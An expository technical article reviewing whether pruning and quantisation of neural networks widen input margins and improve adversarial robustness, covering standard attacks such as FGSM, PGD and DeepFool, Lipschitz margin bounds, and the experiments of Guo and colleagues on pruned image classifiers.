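# Pruning and quantisation as sources of wider margins and adversarial robustness

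## Pruning, quantisation, adversarial examples and margins

Pruning and quantisation are two ways to make a neural network smaller. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them, either one at a time (unstructured pruning) or as whole neurons, filters or layers (structured pruning). Quantisation restricts the weights, the intermediate values called activations, or both, to a small set of values that fit in a few bits. Engineers compress networks to save memory and computing time, and often retrain the compressed network to recover lost accuracy.

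Some researchers have claimed a second benefit, resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, argued that moderate sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) makes nonlinear networks more robust than the dense networks they came from, while excessive pruning makes them more fragile. One possible reason is that compression and retraining move the decision boundary, which separates inputs the network assigns to different classes, farther from the data. An attacker would then have to alter an input more to move it across the boundary.

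The claim is surprising because robustness usually improves as networks grow, and compression removes capacity. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave an intuition for why capacity helps. A straight line can be enough to separate two sets of points, but a boundary that also stays outside a small box around every point may have to bend a great deal. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network and training each version on inputs altered by an attack, a method called adversarial training. When trained against a strong attack, the smallest networks assigned every image to one class, although they could classify digits accurately after ordinary training.

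Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put numbers on the trend. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and fitted the loss with a formula that, for training images of perfect quality, reads

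$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, at a slowing rate. Their best network classified 74% of test images correctly under attack, at a time when the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%, and their extrapolation levels off near 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar slope across many image models, with the success rate of attacks falling by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, though, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who searches for the worst change.

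None of this refutes the claim about compression. The clearest capacity results come from adversarial training, where a network has to fit both ordinary and altered inputs, whereas Guo and colleagues pruned and retrained on ordinary data. For ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues observed only that larger networks better resist a weak, one-step attack. A network with far more weights than its task needs might lose many of them and still be able to form a good boundary. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner reviewed measurements of whether the boundary then moves outwards in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), and found that they conflict. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still described a comprehensive understanding as lacking.

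### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An alteration only counts as adversarial if it is small, so every experiment needs a measure of size. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of $n$ pixel values, and $\delta$ the change that an attacker adds to it. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any one pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, so the attacker may change every value, but none by more than a stated amount $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 a common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which is eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. Results under the two limits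 are therefore not interchangeable, and a network can improve under one while getting worse under the other.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within the limit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. A change $\delta$ shifts a linear score $w^\top x$ by $w^\top \delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the most damaging change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. This equals $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ pixels whose weights have average size $m$, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed.

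The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full allowance in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, this is exactly the worst change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic model that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error, and at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes direction, so one long step may miss adversarial examples well within the limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on stronger attacks, describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

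Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones. Starting from a random point within the limit, the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. With a limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

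FGSM and PGD keep the change to an input within a fixed limit, whereas a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an early attack of this kind for the $\ell_2$ norm. At each step, the algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, uses an exact formula to move to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. With two classes and a score $f$ whose sign decides between them, each step has length $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed changes averaging 2.3% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, against 12% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and its figure came from using one step size for all images, large enough to fool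 the network on 90% of them. DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is a standard set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that maximise different losses, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The settings are the same for every network, so evaluators can't weaken the attacks by tuning them badly. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different kinds of attack matters because some of them fail badly on particular classifiers.

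### Input margins and logit margins

The input margin is the smallest change to an input, in a stated norm, that changes the predicted class. Writing $\hat y(x)$ for that class,

$$d(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}.$$

An adversarial example at distance 0.5 proves that the margin is at most 0.5, but failing to find a closer one doesn't prove that none exists. Attacks can therefore show that a margin is small but not that it is large, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Mądry's network had 56.1% accuracy under a weaker attack and 45.8% under a stronger one, so the ten-point difference was not robustness.

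This asymmetry complicates comparisons between a dense network and its compressed version. An attack that is equally poor on both might still rank them correctly, but compression can change how well the attack works, for example through gradient masking, in which gradients fail to guide an attack to nearby adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of methods that prune for robustness, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) regard evaluation with any single attack as often unreliable.

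Computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ran the FAB attack with no limit on perturbation size on 10,000 test images for each of a set of robustly trained networks. They used the distance to the nearest adversarial example found as the estimate. They checked the estimates by comparing the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. A careful search can therefore come close to AutoAttack's results on such networks, but this agreement isn't guaranteed for networks with misleading gradients.

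The logit margin takes much less computation, only one forward pass. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class (or the correct class, in some papers) and the highest other score. However, it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the final scores by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger and greatly increases the network's reported confidence. But the highest score is still the highest at every point of the input space, so the decision boundary and the input margins don't change.

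Within a single network, the logit margin can still indicate which inputs have larger input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the two margins ranked inputs in much the same order in most of their networks, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, although two networks were exceptions. Ranking inputs within each network is not enough to compare a dense network with a compressed one, because retraining can change the scale of the logits.

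### The bound that connects the two margins

The missing quantity is how fast the scores can change. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ and consider the difference $g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)$ between the predicted class and a rival. A local Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is the most that this difference can change per unit of change in the input, anywhere within a radius $R$ of $x$. An attacker who wants class $k$ to win has to bring the difference down to zero, and a change of size $\|\delta\|$ can lower it by at most $L_k\|\delta\|$. The attacker therefore needs a change at least as large as the gap divided by $L_k$. Taking the most dangerous rival gives the standard bound, which Guo and colleagues adopt from earlier work on robustness guarantees:

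$$d(x) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\, \min_{k \neq \hat y} \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k},\; R \,\right\}.$$

The bound cannot exceed the radius $R$ because the constant $L_k$ is valid only within that radius. For example, a gap of 4 and a constant of 8 give a bound of 0.5 if the constant is valid that far out, but if it is valid only within a radius of 0.3, the bound is 0.3. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the gap to 40 and the constant to 80, so the first bound correctly stays at 0.5.

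The norm used to limit the attack determines how to measure the slope. For $\ell_2$ changes, $L_k$ is the largest $\ell_2$ norm of the score difference's gradient near the input. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, it is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of that gradient, the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels, because the attacker can change every pixel at once, as in Goodfellow's linear example.

The bound is exact for a two-class linear classifier, since the slope is the same everywhere, but it can be very loose for a deep network. The constant is the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, which may not occur between $x$ and the boundary, and in practice researchers often have to use an overestimate of it. A compressed network can therefore have a better bound than its dense original even if their true margins are the same. The bound gives a lower limit on the margin and the attack gives an upper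 limit, and the gap between them may be wide.

Some papers use a quick estimate in place of both. Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, divides the absolute score difference between two classes by the $\ell_2$ norm of its gradient at $x$. The result is the length of DeepFool's first step towards the boundary between those two classes, and it is accurate where the network is nearly linear. Elsewhere it can be larger or smaller than the true distance.

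### How pruning and quantisation proceed

Formally, pruning a network with $p$ weights to a target sparsity $s$ means finding a mask that keeps $p(1-s)$ of the weights and makes the loss as low as possible. Trying every combination is infeasible for all but tiny networks, so the most common shortcut removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, which are assumed to contribute least. Piras and colleagues trace the usual three steps through much of the literature: train the dense network, set the smallest weights to zero, and retrain the remaining weights while the pruned ones stay at zero. One-shot pruning performs these steps once, while iterative pruning repeats the last two to approach the target sparsity gradually.

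Guo and colleagues pruned iteratively, removing a third of the remaining weights in each round, which leaves about 87% of all weights at zero after five rounds. In their deeper CIFAR-10 networks they left the first and last layers dense, because pruning those layers reduced clean accuracy early. Such choices matter when two studies disagree, and so does retraining. Because retraining changes every surviving weight, any change in robustness reflects both the missing weights and the additional training.

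Quantisation starts from a grid of evenly spaced values. The uniform quantiser divides a number by a step size $s$, rounds the result to the nearest integer, clips it to the range that the available bits can represent, and multiplies by $s$ again. For weights on a grid centred at zero,

$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\, q_{\min},\, q_{\max}\big).$$

Four bits allow sixteen integers, say from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2.34, rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.2. A weight of 1.3 becomes 13, which is out of range, so it is clipped to 7 and converts back to 0.7. Inside the range, the error never exceeds half a step. With only sixteen values, reducing that error with a finer step means clipping more weights. Grids for activations often include an offset, since many activations are never negative. In a binarised network, the extreme case, weights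 and sometimes activations have only two possible values.

Post-training quantisation applies this rounding to a finished network without further training. Quantisation-aware training applies the rounding in the forward pass while training or retraining the network, so that the network computes its loss with rounded numbers and the rest of the network can adapt to the rounding error.

Training with rounded weights is difficult because the derivative of rounding is zero except at the jumps between values, where it does not exist. Ordinary backpropagation would therefore give every weight a zero gradient, and training would make no progress. The straight-through gradient estimate avoids this by rounding in the forward pass but treating the derivative of rounding as one in the backward pass, or usually as zero outside the clipping range. The optimiser applies the resulting updates to a full-precision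 copy of the weights. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1 and the full-precision copy of one falls from 0.234 by 0.01 at each update, its rounded value stays at 0.2 for eight updates and drops to 0.1 at the ninth. An attacker who differentiates through rounded activations faces the same gradient problem and may also need the straight-through estimate.

### Two routes to a wider margin

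Under the bound, compression can widen an input margin in two ways. Retraining might produce a network with a larger gap between the scores of the predicted class and its rivals, or the compressed network might have a smaller Lipschitz constant, for instance because pruning has removed connections that carried changes in a pixel to the scores. Either change helps only if the ratio of the gap to the Lipschitz constant rises. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because both quantities grow tenfold.

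Rounding activations complicates the second route. If only the weights are rounded, the network is still a continuous function of its input, and the bound applies as before. If the activations are rounded too, the scores are constant over small regions and jump between them. The Lipschitz constant is zero inside such a region, but the bound's guarantee extends only to the nearest jump, because no finite constant holds across it.

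## Why removing weights might widen the margin

Guo and colleagues claim that moderate sparsity improves robustness, and they support this with theorems for linear classifiers and deep networks. The margin of a linear classifier has an exact formula, but for deep networks they could only bound the Lipschitz constant.

### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$ and predicts the class from its sign. Its input margin is the size of the score divided by the fastest rate at which an attacker can change it:

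$$d_2(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad d_\infty(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Removing a weight lowers both norms, which helps, but it also changes the score. Take $w = (3, 4)$, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 7. Pruning the smaller weight leaves $(0, 4)$, and both norms become 4. What happens to the margin depends on the input:

| Input | Score | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin |
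|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.2, 1)$ | 4.6 → 4 | 0.92 → 1 | 0.66 → 1 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 7 → 4 | 1.4 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

A margin widens when the score falls by a smaller percentage than the norm. Removing the weight lowers the $\ell_2$ norm by 20% and the $\ell_1$ norm by 43%. At $(0.2, 1)$ the weight contributes only 13% of the score, so removing it widens both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ margins. At $(1, 1)$ it contributes 43%, so the $\ell_2$ margin shrinks and the $\ell_\infty$ margin stays the same. The margin grows even more when the weight was lowering the score. At $(-0.5, 1)$, for example, removing it doubles the $\ell_2$ margin from 0.5 to 1.

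Magnitude pruning removes small weights. Removing one lowers the $\ell_1$ norm in proportion to the weight's size, but lowers the $\ell_2$ norm roughly in proportion to its square. Pruning widens the $\ell_\infty$ margin only if the $\ell_1$ norm falls by a larger fraction than the score, and the same holds for the $\ell_2$ margin and the $\ell_2$ norm. Suppose a linear classifier has 99 weights of size 1 and one of size 0.1. Removing the small one lowers the $\ell_1$ norm by 0.1% and the $\ell_2$ norm by 0.005%. If that weight contributed 0.05% of the score, pruning it would slightly widen the $\ell_\infty$ margin and slightly narrow the $\ell_2$ margin.

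Guo and colleagues' first theorem carries this over to averages across a dataset. They assume two equally common classes and a classifier with the same accuracy $t$ on each. Let $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ be the average correctly classified input from each class, $r_2$ the average $\ell_2$ margin with misclassified inputs counted as zero, and $r_\infty$ the accuracy under FGSM with limit $\varepsilon$. Then

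$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

For fixed means, the first fraction is largest when $w$ points in the direction of $\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}$. That direction is usually dense, because the average images of two classes differ at least slightly in most pixels. The second fraction is largest when all the weight is on the pixels where the averages differ most, which may be a single pixel. Sparsity is therefore clearly connected with $\ell_\infty$ robustness but not with $\ell_2$ robustness.

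The $\ell_\infty$ half is weaker than it looks, though, because it only gives an upper bound. It is Markov's inequality, with the average $\ell_\infty$ margin divided by $\varepsilon$ on the right-hand side, so if the average margin is 0.05, at most half of the inputs can have a margin above 0.1. A few inputs with very wide margins can raise the average without making the rest any safer. Accuracy and the two means also depend on $w$, so a classifier that used only the best pixel would score well on the fraction and badly on $t$.

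A small test supported the $\ell_2$ prediction. Guo and colleagues pruned linear classifiers that distinguished ones from sevens, and the average DeepFool distance fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round, before clean accuracy began to drop.

With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector $w_k$, and the theorem becomes a pair of upper bounds with $w_k - \bar w$ in place of $w$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the weight vectors. Subtracting this average leaves every prediction unchanged but can undo the sparsity. If pruning keeps different pixels for different classes, $\bar w$ is generally non-zero at every pixel kept for any class, and so is each difference $w_k - \bar w$.

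### The theorem for ReLU networks

The second theorem covers networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. A neuron that outputs zero is inactive. Guo and colleagues model pruning as a lottery in which each weight in hidden layer $j$ disappears independently with probability $\alpha_j$, and the surviving weights keep their values. For a network with $h$ hidden layers under an $\ell_2$ attack, they prove that the local Lipschitz constant $L_k$ of the score difference satisfies, on average over the random masks,

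$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le C\,\big(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_h;x)\big), \qquad C = \|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|_2 \prod_{j=1}^{h}\|W'_j\|_F.$$

Here $W'_j$ is the unpruned weight matrix of layer $j$, $w_k$ holds the final weights for class $k$, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The function $\eta$ increases with every $\alpha_j$, so the bound falls as the network gets sparser. A similar bound with other norms holds for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

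The proof first tracks how a change in the input passes through the network. Each layer can enlarge the change by at most a factor equal to the norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU never enlarges it, so the product of the norms bounds the Lipschitz constant. If every neuron in a layer is inactive, no change gets through and the product becomes zero. Random pruning can cause this, because a neuron is certain to be inactive if each of its incoming connections is either missing or comes from an inactive neuron. The proof derives $\eta$ from the probability that this happens to every neuron in the last hidden layer.

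The chance that pruning silences a whole layer this way is negligible in a network of realistic size. If 150 active neurons feed a last hidden layer of 100 neurons, pruning would have to remove all 15,000 connections between them. The probability of that is $0.9^{15000}$, or about $10^{-686}$, at 90% sparsity, and about $10^{-65}$ at 99%. A silenced layer would not help anyway. The scores would no longer depend on the image, so the Lipschitz constant would be zero. In a network without bias terms, the case Guo and colleagues analyse, the scores themselves would also be zero, leaving no gap between the classes.

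The same assumptions support a more useful bound, because random pruning also shrinks the norms. Removing a share $\alpha$ of a matrix's weights at random multiplies its expected squared Frobenius norm by $1-\alpha$, so the expected norm is at most $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ times the original. For two hidden layers that are each 90% sparse, the expected product of norms is at most a tenth of its original value. If pruning had no other effect, guaranteed margins would grow considerably.

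### What a smaller bound leaves open

Pruning also changes the scores, which the theorem does not cover. In a linear classifier with many weights of similar size, removing 75% of the weights at random cuts the $\ell_2$ norm to about half, which is the kind of improvement the theorem predicts. But the average score falls to a quarter, so the typical $\ell_2$ margin halves. The $\ell_1$ norm also falls to about a quarter, so the $\ell_\infty$ margin is roughly unchanged.

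The steep loss of robustness beyond a certain sparsity is compatible with the proof in the paper by Guo and colleagues, because once pruning removes weights that the network needs, the gap between the scores can shrink faster than the Lipschitz constant. A NeurIPS reviewer saw the loss as a reason to doubt the proof and complained that the experiments did not reflect the bounds.

An upper bound on the constant can also fall while the constant itself rises. Compare the two matrices

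$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Pruning one weight of $A$ to give $A'$ lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.73 but raises the spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62. The spectral norm is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and it is the true $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. The removed weight had been cancelling part of the layer's response to a change in both inputs at once. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* develops a theory in which some kinds of compressibility are associated with larger norms of this sort.

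Conversely, a robustness bound can improve without any change to the network or its decision boundary. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, tightened the guarantee for a fixed ReLU network by using its inactive neurons. Within a small enough radius of an input, neurons far below their activation threshold stay inactive. They contribute nothing there, so the analysis can delete their rows from the weight matrices and use the norms of what remains. Inactive neurons improve Guo and colleagues' bound only if a whole layer is inactive. Requiring more neurons to stay inactive gives smaller norms but a smaller radius, and Muthukumar and Sulam choose the balance separately for each input. For typical settings, they report Lipschitz constants two to three times smaller than the global one.

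The random masks also differ from practice, where pruning typically removes the weights smallest in absolute value. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the smallest half account for about 7% of the squared Frobenius norm. Removing them lowers the norm by less than 4%, whereas removing a random half would lower it by about 29%. Magnitude pruning therefore changes the scores less, but it also lacks most of the reduction in norms on which the argument relies.

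Retraining may then reverse any remaining reduction. The theorem keeps the surviving weights fixed, but Guo and colleagues retrained their networks after each round of pruning. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, observed that weight norms keep growing during ordinary training. In one of their networks, the product of the spectral norms kept rising after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. A pruned and retrained network could therefore have larger norms than its dense original, and a correspondingly larger score gap.

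A follow-up paper avoids the random masks. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, bound the Lipschitz constant by the product of the weight norms,

$$L_k \le \|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|_q \prod_{j=1}^{h}\|W_j\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,\quad q\in\{1,2\}.$$

They also set $p=0$, which turns each norm into a count of non-zero weights, and take the result as a link between sparsity and robustness. The theorem does not allow this, since it only covers $q=1$, where $p$ is infinite, and $q=2$, where $p$ is 2. A count of non-zero weights could not bound the Lipschitz constant anyway, because doubling every weight raises the constant without changing the count.

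Their other reading, that weights closer to zero make a network more robust, follows for the bound on the constant. For the margin, scale is again a problem, because halving the final weights also halves the score gap. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, offers a rough check. Bartlett and colleagues found that it made no visible difference to logit margins after dividing them by a measure of the weight norms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pruning does not always produce a robust network, and they add adversarial retraining.

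### Wide margins make compression easier

Even if sparse networks did tend to have wide margins, the margins might have made the sparsity possible rather than resulted from it. A classifier with wide margins can tolerate more of the error that compression introduces. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, give a procedure that converts a wide margin into sparsity.

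The simplest case is a linear classifier $c$ of length 1, with inputs of length 1 and an $\ell_2$ margin of at least $\gamma$ on every training example. The procedure keeps each weight $c_i$ with probability $p_i = 8c_i^2/\gamma^2$, provided that this is at most 1, and rescales each kept weight to $c_i/p_i$. The rescaling leaves the expected score of any input unchanged. The expected number of kept weights is the sum of the $p_i$, which is $8/\gamma^2$. The variance of the score is at most $\gamma^2/8$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the score of a given training example moves by less than $\gamma$ with probability at least 7/8, in which case its predicted class doesn't change.

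With $\gamma = 0.1$, about 800 weights are enough, whether the original classifier had ten thousand or a million. The margin makes this compression possible, and halving it raises the number of weights needed to 3,200.

The sparse classifier can have a much narrower margin than the original. Suppose $c$ has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each, so its length is 1, and an input has a score of 0.1. Each weight survives with probability 0.08 and becomes 0.125. Around 800 survivors give the new vector a length of about 3.5. The expected score is still 0.1, but dividing it by the new length gives a margin of only about 0.03, less than a third of the original 0.1. The fact that wide-margin classifiers compress well therefore does not show that compression widens the margin.

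For deep networks, the argument takes the form of a generalisation bound, a limit on the error rate on new data. Suppose a compressed network $g$ has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, and its scores stay within about $\gamma$ of those of the original $f$ on $m$ training examples. With high probability, Arora and colleagues show,

$$L_0(g) \le \hat L_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{m}}\right),$$

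where $L_0(g)$ is the error rate of $g$ on new data and $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples on which the logit margin of $f$ is at most $\gamma$. When $f$ has large logit margins, $\gamma$ can be large without raising the first term. That leaves room for cruder compression, a smaller $q$ and a smaller second term. The bound covers only the compressed network, although Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, later extended the approach to the original.

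How much compression a margin allows depends on the weight norms. In one of their proofs, Arora and colleagues compress each weight matrix by dropping its weak directions, those whose singular values fall below a fraction $\delta$ of the largest. An error made in one layer can grow in every later layer, so the permitted cutoff is

$$\delta \;\propto\; \frac{\gamma}{\prod_i \|A_i\|_2},$$

where $A_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $\|A_i\|_2$ its spectral norm. The number of directions left is at most proportional to $1/\delta^2$. Doubling the logit margin relative to the norms therefore cuts this limit to a quarter.

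The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so this ratio also sets a guaranteed input margin. A network with a large ratio already has a wide guaranteed margin and a high tolerance for compression before it is compressed.

Compression that changes every score by at most $\tau$ can change the logit margin by at most $2\tau$, because the top score may fall while a rival rises. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) applies this inequality to adversarially altered inputs. If the original network has a logit margin above $2\tau$ everywhere within the attacker's limit, and compression changes the scores there by at most $\tau$, the compressed network keeps the original's robustness.

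Bartlett and colleagues reach a related conclusion about margins and norms without compressing a particular network. Their bound on the error rate has a term proportional to $R/\gamma$, where for a ReLU network like theirs

$$R = \Big(\prod_i \|A_i\|_2\Big)\left(\sum_i \frac{b_i^{2/3}}{\|A_i\|_2^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}$$

and $b_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A_i$. The proof replaces weight matrices with sparse approximations, much as in the linear example, and a larger margin allows coarser ones. Because raw logit margins depend on the scale of the weights, a bound that did not divide by the norms would be invalid, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out.

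Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with random ones. The two networks had similar-looking raw logit margins, but after division by $R$, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins.

Inputs with low margins were also more sensitive to noise. Random noise changed the predicted class for 5.86% of images when added to the 100 inputs with the lowest margins, and for 0.04% when added to high-margin inputs. This comparison is within one network, so it does not test whether dividing by $R$ makes margins comparable between networks.

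Arora and colleagues also use random noise to explain why real networks compress further than their spectral norms suggest. On VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, the main quantity in Bartlett and colleagues' bound came to about $10^{15}$, too large to explain the network's performance. A bound based on these norms is calculated as if every layer amplified an error as much as it could. When Arora and colleagues injected Gaussian noise into a layer, at 10% of the norm of that layer's input, the noise shrank quickly relative to the signal in the layers above.

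They measure this stability with a quantity called the layer cushion, the largest $\mu_i$ for which

$$\mu_i\,\|A_i\|_F\,\|z\| \le \|A_i z\|$$

holds for the input $z$ that the layer receives from each training example. A large cushion means that real data line up with the strong directions of the matrix, while random noise spreads across all directions and mostly dies out. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they estimated that the twelfth layer of VGG-19 needs about 23,000 parameters instead of its 2.4 million. For the sixth layer the estimate came out at almost six times the actual number, so the theory permits no compression there.

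An AlexNet trained on correct labels had larger cushions than one trained on shuffled labels, so compressibility depends partly on the data and exists before pruning starts.

An attacker, however, can choose a change that lines up with the strong directions that carry the signal, rather than a random one, and the network will carry that change through too. A network can therefore be highly compressible and still have narrow input margins. Noise stability explains why pruning often does little harm to clean accuracy, but it gives much less reason to expect robustness.

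Wide margins could therefore make networks easier to compress, or the data and the training method could produce both. It is also unclear where wide margins come from, since Bartlett and colleagues note that no analysis had yet shown that ordinary training finds them. Selection can make the cause harder to identify. If researchers prune many networks and report only those that kept their accuracy, those networks will tend to be the ones that had wide margins before pruning.

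Guo and colleagues compared pruned networks with the dense networks they came from, but this comparison mixes the effects of pruning and retraining. Retraining a dense copy for just as long would show the effect of the extra training alone. Measuring the pruned network before retraining would isolate the effect of removing weights, which is the only effect their theorem addresses.

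## Pruned networks retrained on ordinary data: what the tests found

For MNIST, Guo and colleagues used LeNet-300-100, which has two fully connected hidden layers, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10, they used two deeper networks, a VGG-like network with 12 convolutional layers and ResNet-32, which has 31. They trained ten dense copies of each network, pruned and retrained them in rounds, and attacked them after every round.

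For $\ell_\infty$ robustness they measured accuracy under FGSM and a randomised variant of it. For $\ell_2$ robustness they measured the average distance to the adversarial examples found by DeepFool and by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower search for the smallest change. Both rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. In their linear classifiers, by contrast, the $\ell_2$ distance started to shrink after the first round.

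This rise is the main evidence that moderate pruning helps, but none of these attacks reliably finds the nearest adversarial example. Guo and colleagues noted that the ResNets resisted some of DeepFool's examples. DeepFool doesn't limit the size of the change, so a failure means only that the attack didn't reach a boundary. Guo and colleagues also computed CLEVER scores, which approximate a lower bound on the margin without running an attack. Because the scores are approximate, a higher score doesn't guarantee a wider margin.

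### Over-pruning

Robustness can fall while clean accuracy still looks fine, and Guo and colleagues warn against such "over-pruning". They saw a similar rise and fall when they left the weights in place and added a penalty on activations to the training loss, which makes more neurons output zero. The second column gives the share of inactive neurons among those that feed the last layer:

| Network | Inactive neurons | Accuracy under FGSM | Mean DeepFool distance | Clean accuracy |
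|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.3% | 28.6% | 1.32 | 98.20% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.9% | 39.9% | 1.59 | 98.27% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.2% | 21.0% | 1.14 | 97.96% |
| LeNet-5 | 51.3% | 73.9% | 2.78 | 99.11% |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 77.3% | 3.17 | 99.19% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 67.4% | 2.08 | 99.10% |

Between the last two rows, the DeepFool distance drops by a third but clean accuracy drops by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would not notice the loss of robustness.

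Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned networks, which they downloaded along with the dense originals. LeNet-5 at 99.07% sparsity did worse than its dense original on both measures, with an accuracy under FGSM of 67.9% against 78.9% and a mean DeepFool distance of 1.74 against 2.72. LeNet-300-100 at 98.21% sparsity had higher accuracy under FGSM than its dense original (38.2% against 26.6%) but a smaller mean DeepFool distance (1.11 against 1.39).

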